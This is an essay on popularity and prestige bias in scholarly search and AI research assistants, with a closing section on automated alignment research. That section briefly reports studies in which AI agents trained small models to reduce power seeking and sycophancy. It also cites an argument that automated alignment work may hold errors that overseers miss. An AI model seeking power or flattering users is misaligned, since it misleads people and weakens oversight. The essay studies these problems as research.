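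Correcting for position also leaves prestige untouched. A user who sees both a famous and an obscure paper may click on the famous one because of its author. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2021) treats popularity as a confounder, meaning something that affects both what a system shows and what people choose. Its remedy is to estimate how often users would choose an item at each level of popularity *z*, then average over the levels:

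P(chosen | do(shown)) = Σ P(chosen | shown, *z*) × P(*z*)

The "do" means that the system shows the item by intervention, regardless of its popularity. Suppose readers would click on a paper 30% of the time if it were famous and 10% of the time if it were obscure, and one paper in five is famous. The paper's score is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, whether it is famous or obscure.

This method resembles the experiments that swapped labels between papers, but the system has to infer the effect of fame from past behaviour. If famous papers are also better in ways that the data don't record, averaging removes the effect of that quality along with the effect of fame. The method can also add a chosen level of popularity back into the ranking, such as a forecast of what will soon be popular. That makes sense for a shop, but in a scholarly tool it would bring back the preference that the first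 step removed.

### Which findings benefit

The most useful change for a new finding is to keep citations and clicks out of the relevance score. Equal expected exposure then gives a trial published last month the same chance of being seen as an older, well-known paper with the same relevance grade. Removing the effect of popularity helps in a similar way. Inverse-propensity weighting helps only after some people have seen the trial. A running account of attention gives the trial no initial advantage, because both its totals start at zero.

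Treating papers equally does less for a minority finding. In the earlier example, 45 studies link screens to poor sleep and five do not. An assistant that reads ten of these 50 papers at random will read one of the five on average. This ranking is fair over many users, but in 31% of reports the assistant will read none of the five, so those users will see no sign of a disagreement.

Methods that diversify results try to improve each list instead. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced the best-known one, maximal marginal relevance, in 1998. It builds a list one item at a time, and gives each remaining item the score

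*λ* × (relevance) − (1 − *λ*) × (similarity to the closest item already chosen)

Suppose *λ* is 0.7 and the list already contains a study that links phones to poor sleep. A second such study, with relevance 0.79 and similarity 0.95, scores 0.27. A paper arguing that poor sleep leads to phone use, with relevance 0.74 and similarity 0.70, scores 0.31, so it goes next on the list.

The result depends on how the system measures similarity. Embeddings reflect a text's subject more than its position, so they might give the dissenting paper a similarity of 0.93. Its score would then be 0.24, and it would not be selected. Ranking for diversity with embeddings is therefore more likely to add a paper on caffeine than one that disputes the main claim. To keep dissenting findings in the results, the system would have to compare what the papers conclude, for example by having a language model label each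 finding first.

Singh and Joachims distinguish diversity, which serves the reader, from fairness, which entitles the ranked items to attention. In scientific disputes, the reader's interest is usually the stronger reason to show both sides.

Fairness between groups of authors has even less to do with protecting dissent. A tool could double the exposure of researchers in poorer countries by adding studies that all support the accepted view. The same rule would reduce the exposure of famous professors at rich universities, one of whom might have written the best dissenting paper. There are good reasons to treat authors fairly, but we learn little about how a tool treats findings from testing whether it does so.

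### Tests on Semantic Scholar searches

The largest public tests of fair ranking on scientific papers measured fairness between groups of authors. They were part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets shared tasks for search researchers. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes the first test, in which teams reordered short lists of papers from real Semantic Scholar searches. Many of the 635 test queries came up repeatedly, so teams could vary the order each time.

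The organisers grouped authors by the wealth of the country where they worked and, separately, by h-index, and did not reveal either grouping until the teams had submitted their rankings. They compared each group's share of exposure with its share of relevance. They also assumed that after a relevant paper in first place, only 15% of readers would go on to the second.

A random shuffle did well on fairness but worst on quality. Which systems were fairest also depended on how the groups were defined, so a system that was fair to authors in poorer countries was not necessarily fair to authors with a low h-index. Developers of scholarly tools who want to protect several kinds of paper would have to test fairness for each kind.

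The test had two other weaknesses that matter for assistants. It counted a paper as relevant if someone had clicked on it, and Biega and colleagues warn that users may favor papers by well-known authors, which is the bias the task was meant to counteract. The lists also included only the top six results from Semantic Scholar, so reordering them could not add a paper that the original search had ranked lower.

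The next year's task used 200 queries, each repeated 100 times, and corrected the click data for position. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports on 28 entries from six teams. The score was the distance between the groups' exposure and their target exposure, so lower was better. In the reordering task, scores ranged from 0.43 to 1.07. The best entries all varied the order between repeats of a query and used outside resources such as word embeddings. The descriptions were too brief to show which of these helped most, but the leading team owed its score more to low disparity than to high relevance.

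Weighting the ranking toward groups of authors worked less well. *University of Washington at TREC 2020 Fairness Ranking Track* (2020) describes an entry that inferred authors' characteristics and balanced them against relevance. In the task that searched the full collection, the team's plain keyword search scored 0.75, where lower is better. Its other entries scored between 0.77 and 1.06, and judging by their labels, scores got worse as author characteristics were given more weight. The same happened in the reordering task. One likely reason is that the extra weight moved irrelevant papers up the list, which the score also penalises.

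The organisers switched to Wikimedia articles in 2021, according to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), so these two rounds remain the main TREC evidence on scholarly search. Neither round measured whether new, minority or dissenting findings gained exposure.

### Fair ranking inside an assistant

Kim and Diaz ran the first systematic test of fair ranking in retrieval-augmented generation. They combined three search methods with four language models and tested the 12 resulting systems on seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and classification. The documents came from users' own histories and included academic papers in one task and news articles in another. Each model received five documents at a time.

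The researchers first gave each document to the model on its own and called it useful if the answer improved. They then replaced the fixed ranking with a random draw that favoured documents with higher search scores:

P(document drawn next) ∝ exp(score*ᵅ*)

The scores ran from 1 to 2, and a higher *α* made the ranking less random. At *α* = 1, the document with the highest score was only 2.7 times as likely to come first as the one with the lowest. At *α* = 8, the order hardly ever changed. For each question, the team sampled 100 rankings, had the model answer using each one, and averaged the quality of the answers.

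The table shows how answer quality changed compared with a fixed ranking, across the 12 systems. Quality is scaled so that 1 is the best result any version of the same model achieved. The fixed rankings scored 0.24 to 0.67 with academic papers and 0.22 to 0.45 with news.

| Disparity of exposure (1 = fixed order, 0 = random) | Change with academic papers | Change with news articles |
|---|---|---|
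| 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.15 to +0.14 | 0.00 to +0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.05 to +0.06 | 0.00 to +0.03 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.18 to +0.19 | −0.01 to +0.07 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.29 to +0.06 | −0.03 to +0.11 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | −0.20 to −0.03 | −0.15 to −0.05 |

A little randomness did not make answers worse in the news task and may have improved them. Kim and Diaz suggest that it sometimes replaced a distracting document with a useful one that the fixed ranking had left out. Near-complete randomness clearly made answers worse. At levels in between, almost none of the losses were statistically significant, but for the task with academic papers this is weak evidence that randomness is harmless. One system's score there fell from 0.286 to about zero, and even that loss was not significant, probably because there were too few cases.

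Random selection would also harm scientific search more than it harmed these tasks. In the news task, 31% of the documents were useful, so five picked at random would usually include a useful one. Almost none of the 108 million abstracts in Semantic Scholar would help with a question about phones and sleep. An assistant should therefore randomise only among papers already judged relevant by a good test. The language models in the experiment were also small and old by today's standards.

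Fairer retrieval usually led the models to use their sources more evenly, but they used fewer of them because more of the retrieved documents were unhelpful. When only a few documents were useful, the models relied on those, which undid part of the gain in fairness. A fairness measure based only on search results can therefore overstate how fairly the finished report treats papers.

*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026), a small follow-up study, found that random draws do not correct bias in the relevance scores themselves. The study asked GPT-4o-mini to name role models in various fields from Wikipedia biographies, half of which were about women, and gave it five biographies at a time.

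| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Answers correctly tied to a source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12.5% | 86.5% |
| Random draw, as in Kim and Diaz | 9.4% | 77.9% |
| About half the places reserved for women | 29.2% | 87.5% |
| Random draw, corrected toward equal exposure | 52.3% | 61.0% |

The random draw followed scores that already favoured men, so it left women no better off. Reserving places more than doubled women's exposure without reducing accuracy, but their share was still below half, apparently because their biographies tended to fill the lower places. Full correction achieved equality, but the share of answers that the model could tie to a source fell by a quarter or more compared with the fixed ranking. A random draw could fail in the same way in scholarly tools if their relevance scores favour conventional wording, because an equal chance among high-scoring papers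 would not help a dissenting paper with a low score.

Other recent work targets the answer instead of the exposure. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the political slant or the gender balance of the documents in each position and measured how four language models' answers changed. They approximated the result with a weighted sum:

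bias of answers ≈ constant + *w₁* × (bias in position 1) + *w₂* × (bias in position 2) + …

This predicted the bias of answers in new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. The weights differed between models, and some were negative, so moving a document up can occasionally shift answers away from the side it supports. It is therefore too simple to assume that all documents above the cut-off influence answers equally. The team's method picks the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias within a limit, and it reduced bias in most settings.

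The questions in that study had two equally good answers, so an even split was a sensible goal, but most scientific disputes are not so balanced. If 45 sound trials find an effect and five do not, an assistant that backed each side half the time would mislead its users. The method could aim for a different split, but someone would first have to decide which split the evidence warrants.

The average gap between groups can shrink while the gap in one topic grows, so *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures the gap separately in each of nine topics. A scholarly tool could likewise become fairer overall but less fair in one field, such as sleep research.

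None of these methods helps a paper that the search never returns. Taghavi and colleagues found that embedding search repeatedly misses the same subjects, and they propose changing the index to fix this. Their system predicts which subjects a search will miss and stores extra versions of documents about them, with short clarifications from a trusted reference work. This could connect a newly coined term with the familiar phrase for the same thing, if the reference work already covers it. The added text can contain errors if a language model writes it, and anyone who controls the reference work could manipulate results.

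### Why human reference lists are a poor target

Developers usually tune a ranking by measuring how many of a published paper's references the system finds. A system therefore scores higher when it copies authors' citation habits, including their neglect of contrary evidence. Färber and colleagues cite a review of about 52 studies that found that articles supporting an author's claim receive roughly twice as many citations as articles critical of it.

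Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, questioned this target more directly. They took 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and had a language model rate how relevant each cited paper was to the paper citing it. The model rated 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% and 88% of the papers in lists of the same length from the two best AI rerankers.

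The comparison favours the rerankers because they and the judge did nearly the same task, comparing the full text of the citing paper with the title and abstract of the candidate. Authors also cite statistical methods, software and classic models for good reasons that aren't apparent from an abstract. The team did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts. The result therefore supports the claim that reference lists measure something other than relevance to the topic more strongly than the claim that the rerankers chose better papers.

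Personal ties explain only a small part of the gap. About 5% of human citations went to work by the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, roughly 2.5 times the rate for the best rerankers. But the judge rated those citations no less relevant than the others, so removing them would not improve the lists.

Tools also score higher on the benchmark when they follow citations. Sahu and colleagues' system found fewer than 20% of the human references with ordinary searches, and more than 80% when it also collected the papers cited by its results. It needed up to 10,000 candidates to reach that level. A developer who maximised this score could make an assistant worse at finding new work.

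*Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* found that adding citation counts to the ranking did not help, even though the goal was to match human citations. Changes that used only the text did help. Searching for each sentence twice, once alone and once with the two sentences before it, and merging the results raised the share of correct references in the top 25 from 71.2% to 76.4%. Giving keyword matches some weight raised it further, to 76.9%. The test covered 14,735 sentences from reviews in astrophysics and related fields, and results may differ in other subjects.

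Ranking by relevance alone also falls short, since ten near-identical papers can all be relevant. Sahu and colleagues therefore also scored how well each list covered different topics without repetition. Among the top 100 papers, a reranker that generated arguments for and against including each paper scored 80 for coverage and 40 for relevance, while one based on embeddings scored 65 and 58. Combining the two gave scores of 76 and 54, each four points below the better single result. Expert ratings of relevance, quality and what each paper adds would be a better target than any of these scores, but they are expensive to collect.

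### Whether equal exposure promotes bad work

The main objection to these methods is that obscure papers are often obscure because they are weak. Ranking them higher could fill reports with poor studies, and readers would have to judge quality themselves instead of relying on citations as they do now.

Any method that equates relevance with merit can give weak studies as much exposure as strong ones. For example, a badly run survey on phones and sleep can match the question as closely as a large trial. Singh and Joachims' rule and the one by Diaz and colleagues both allow for unequal merit, but leave developers to measure it. Citation counts are a poor measure of merit because they hardly predict whether a finding will replicate.

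If developers want to keep some of the information in citations, they can at least adjust for age. One simple version is

adjusted score = (citations + 5)/(expected citations + 5)

where the expected number is the average for papers of the same age and field. A classic with 600 citations, where 300 would be normal, scores 1.98. A two-year-old paper with 30, where 10 would be normal, scores 2.33, although the classic has 20 times as many citations. The added fives are an arbitrary choice that keeps very new papers near 1, so a month-old trial with no citations is treated as unknown instead of bad. The adjustment does nothing for a paper that a whole field has chosen to ignore. It should therefore count for little, perhaps only to break ties.

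Checking the research itself addresses the objection better. An assistant could look up whether a journal has retracted the paper, then read the methods for sample size, a control group and whether the data could support the claim. It should read them without seeing the author names, journal or citation count, because prestige may influence its verdict. The check should also be a separate step, because Kawada and Kellis found that models can miss errors while solving a problem.

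Predictions of replicability by people and machines have correlated only modestly with actual replication results, so such checks can't support a fine-grained ranking by quality. They are better suited to removing papers with clear faults, after which the system can share exposure among the rest. But a model may misclassify an unfamiliar method as a bad one, which would hurt the most original work. An assistant could reduce that risk by listing the papers it removed and why.

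A separate search for counter-evidence finds minority and dissenting results more dependably than a random draw. If most of the studies it found linked phones to poor sleep, the assistant would then search for trials that found no effect and for papers arguing that poor sleep increases phone use, and reserve a few places for the best results. In the example with 50 studies, this could nearly eliminate the 31% chance of missing all five dissenting ones, provided that the search correctly identified them. Tikoo's result with reserved places suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small, though choosing biographies by gender is much easier than choosing papers by conclusion.

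Reserved places can create false balance. If 500 sound studies agree and one poor study does not, the poor one would get a place it does not merit. The assistant should apply quality checks to the reserved places too, and leave them empty if nothing passes. Its report also needs to state how many studies each side has and how strong they are, because the mix of papers it read would no longer reflect the literature.

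## Consequences for AI alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, including systems that become more capable than the people overseeing them. It covers ways to train systems to be honest and safe, tests for harmful behaviour, and methods for keeping control of a system that misbehaves.

AI alignment research might seem especially exposed to popularity bias. The field is young, so many of its results have had little time to gather citations. Much of its work appears as preprints, company reports and forum posts, which lack a journal's name and may be missing from academic indexes. Its researchers also disagree about which approaches will work on future systems, so a neglected approach could prove important. And AI systems now do some of this research, so a bias in what they read could affect which safety methods developers try.

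### How much of the field academic indexes cover

Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 6,062 items on alignment for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Only 707, or 12%, were arXiv papers. Another 2,138 were posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss ideas, and 1,326 came from blogs and personal sites. Excluding transcripts, wiki entries and newsletter summaries, which often describe work published elsewhere, raises arXiv's share only to 15%. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*.

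These counts give a short post the same weight as a full paper, and the balance may have changed since 2022. But they suggest that an assistant limited to a database of scientific papers, as Asta is, would miss many of the field's ideas. A deep research agent that searches the open web can reach forum posts, though it depends on a general search engine to rank them. Kirchner and colleagues observed that sharing ideas quickly across many media also made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter.

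*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a more recent map. Its author had the language model Claude find about 350 safety papers, then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude kept the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety, and the database now holds close to 4,000. This method can find new papers that nobody has cited, whereas Asta's citation step leads back to older work. But the method misses papers that cite fewer than three of the starting papers, and the author acknowledges a bias toward that starting set. Blog posts and other work outside arXiv are also under-represented.

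The map missed two papers from Transformer Circuits, a website where Anthropic researchers publish studies of how language models work internally. A former member of that team commented that the arXiv copies had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the web pages instead. A search engine that ranks papers by citations to their arXiv copies could therefore rank some of the field's best-known work low.

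Gaps in an index are different from popularity bias, because an index without forum posts leaves out famous and unknown authors alike. Searching specialised collections could fill some of the gaps. The Alignment Research Dataset includes forum posts, but one of its maintainers wrote in a comment on the map that the public copy was out of date and the code needed work.

### Prestige labels on alignment papers

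Jinadu and colleagues tested how prestige affects which papers models recommend by swapping prestige labels between prominent and obscure papers on 25 topics, including "LLM Alignment". The result for alignment is mildly reassuring, since swapping changed only 27.3% of recommendations, compared with 39.2% overall, and only one topic had a lower rate. Boosting the labels of moderately prominent papers changed 21.9% of alignment recommendations, about the same as the overall 21.7%. If the boosted rate mostly reflects random variation, swapping added only about 5 percentage points for alignment, compared with 17.5 overall.

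The result is based on ten questions and 50 papers, so a different set of questions could change the topic's rank. The topic's name suggests a focus on language models, which are only part of alignment research. The experiment also didn't test how models treat forum posts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that alignment fares worse than other subjects.

### AI systems that do alignment research

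In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to fix ten problems in small language models. The problems included power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

At the start of each run, four "librarian" agents searched the web, read papers and wrote a shared survey of known methods, with a recipe for each. Five automated researchers, all built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the survey, searched the web again, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and posted its score for the others to see.

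The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten problems. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of them, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the humans had no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The agents' methods were often very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an idea that Wei and colleagues published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature.

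That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't rule out others. The agents all used the same language model, saw each other's scores and could extend each other's code, so they might have converged regardless of what they read. The rules also banned learning from a stronger model, which excluded some alternatives. Most importantly, the most famous method may also be the best, and the study didn't compare it with lesser-known methods that work equally well.

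On two of the problems, the agents also abandoned their first approach and switched to preference optimisation once it scored better. Reading the literature seemed to help. In a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Each version ran only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

In two further runs, the agents could use only ideas that a language model rated as novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' ordinary ideas were about as novel as the humans'. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

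### AI systems that judge alignment research

Automating the field would also require models that can tell which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, only narrowly above chance. The team estimated that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing.

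The models judged the proposals without searching the literature, so their low scores are not evidence of popularity bias. Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own preferences at only −0.22 to 0.12. The models could apparently recognise the novelty that researchers valued, but they gave it little weight when choosing. This doesn't help new approaches, but it is different from favouring famous work.

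Shortcuts for judging quality could introduce a stronger bias. When selecting proposals for the test, Baig and colleagues treated similarity to human-written proposals as a sign of quality. They judged the resulting proposals better but less novel. *TastyBench* instead measures research taste by how well a model predicts the rate at which papers gain citations, although its authors suspect this measure is flawed. Training a model to do well on *TastyBench* would teach it to predict popularity.

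### Whether automation could entrench today's approaches

Automated researchers might make today's leading approaches harder to displace. They would read a literature dominated by those approaches and add similar work for later systems to read, while alternatives got little attention. Only some of this argument's premises are based on measurements.

| Premise | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|
| Automated researchers build on existing literature | Measured in the system by Chen and colleagues |
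| They favour leading approaches more than the results justify | Assumed; the agents converged, but nobody compared equally good alternatives |
| Different companies' models favour the same approaches | Measured for papers on one machine-learning topic, assumed for alignment methods |
| Their output strengthens the preference in later systems | Assumed; within single runs, the variety of methods fell only slightly |
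| Reviewers fail to correct the preference | Assumed; models judge proposals poorly, but people can still intervene |
| A neglected approach would work better | Assumed |

AI models used for research could realistically shape later models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. If companies adopted this practice, the methods one model chose would shape its successor, which might then do the next round of research.

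The premise about reviewers has theoretical support. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment work is hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. They are concerned with false confidence in general, and a neglected alternative would be only one possible cause of it.

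Automation could also narrow the field without popularity bias. Chen and colleagues' agents improve a method by scoring it on benchmarks, so they can't work this way on problems without benchmarks. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in other sciences, where AI use was more common on topics with plentiful data. Even well-known approaches to problems without benchmarks could lose attention.

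Alignment researchers are probably less likely to notice a neglected idea now than in 2022, since a single map now lists nearly 4,000 papers. This weakens one reply to the entrenchment argument, which is that their community is small enough to notice such ideas. Researchers in the *TASTE* study discussed their disagreements in pairs, and in about 9% of cases the main cause was that one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Researchers who read the same forum may also overlook the same ideas.

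Automated researchers could instead broaden the field by making unusual ideas cheap to try. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each agent and $150 an hour for each human researcher. A person may hesitate to spend a year on an unfashionable method, but a laboratory can give an agent two days to try it. Laboratories may not do so, however. In this study, agents that explored more widely did not get better scores, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from did not help either. A laboratory that cares only about benchmark scores therefore has little reason to ask for variety.

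The agents may also have been right to converge. If preference optimisation works best, avoiding it for the sake of variety would make systems less safe. The study gives this argument some support, because for all ten problems the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But this doesn't show that the chosen methods were better than the untried ones. The argument is weakest for the safety of future systems, where researchers often have no test of whether an agreed approach is correct.

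### A feasible test

The most useful premise to test is the second in the table, that agents favour leading approaches more than the results justify. It is easier to test here than in most fields because Chen and colleagues' evaluator scores each training method and the team has released its code.

Researchers could take about 60 published methods, some famous and some obscure, and run each one three times on the same small model. At 30 minutes a run, the training would take 90 hours on one GPU. They could then match famous methods with obscure ones that scored about the same, forming perhaps 20 pairs, and describe all the methods in the same format and at the same length.

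Automated researchers would see one pair of methods at a time and choose which to try first, before seeing any scores. Some would see the real authors and citation counts, some would see these labels swapped, and others would see neither. If the choices followed the swapped labels, prestige would be the cause. If the agents still preferred the famous methods without labels, they might be recognising them from training. With no bias, they would choose the famous method half the time. Detecting a rate of 60% would take about 195 independent choices in each condition, and adding new pairs would be better than repeating the same ones.

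A longer version of the experiment could test entrenchment itself. After each round, researchers would add the agents' results to the survey that agents read in the next round, while a comparison group kept the original survey. If the range of methods shrank faster in the group with the updated survey, feedback would be the likely reason. Adding forum posts to some surveys would also show whether leaving them out changes what the agents try.

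Research that no benchmark can score would need expert ratings, which are much less reliable. In the *TASTE* study, researchers' first judgements agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about after discussion.
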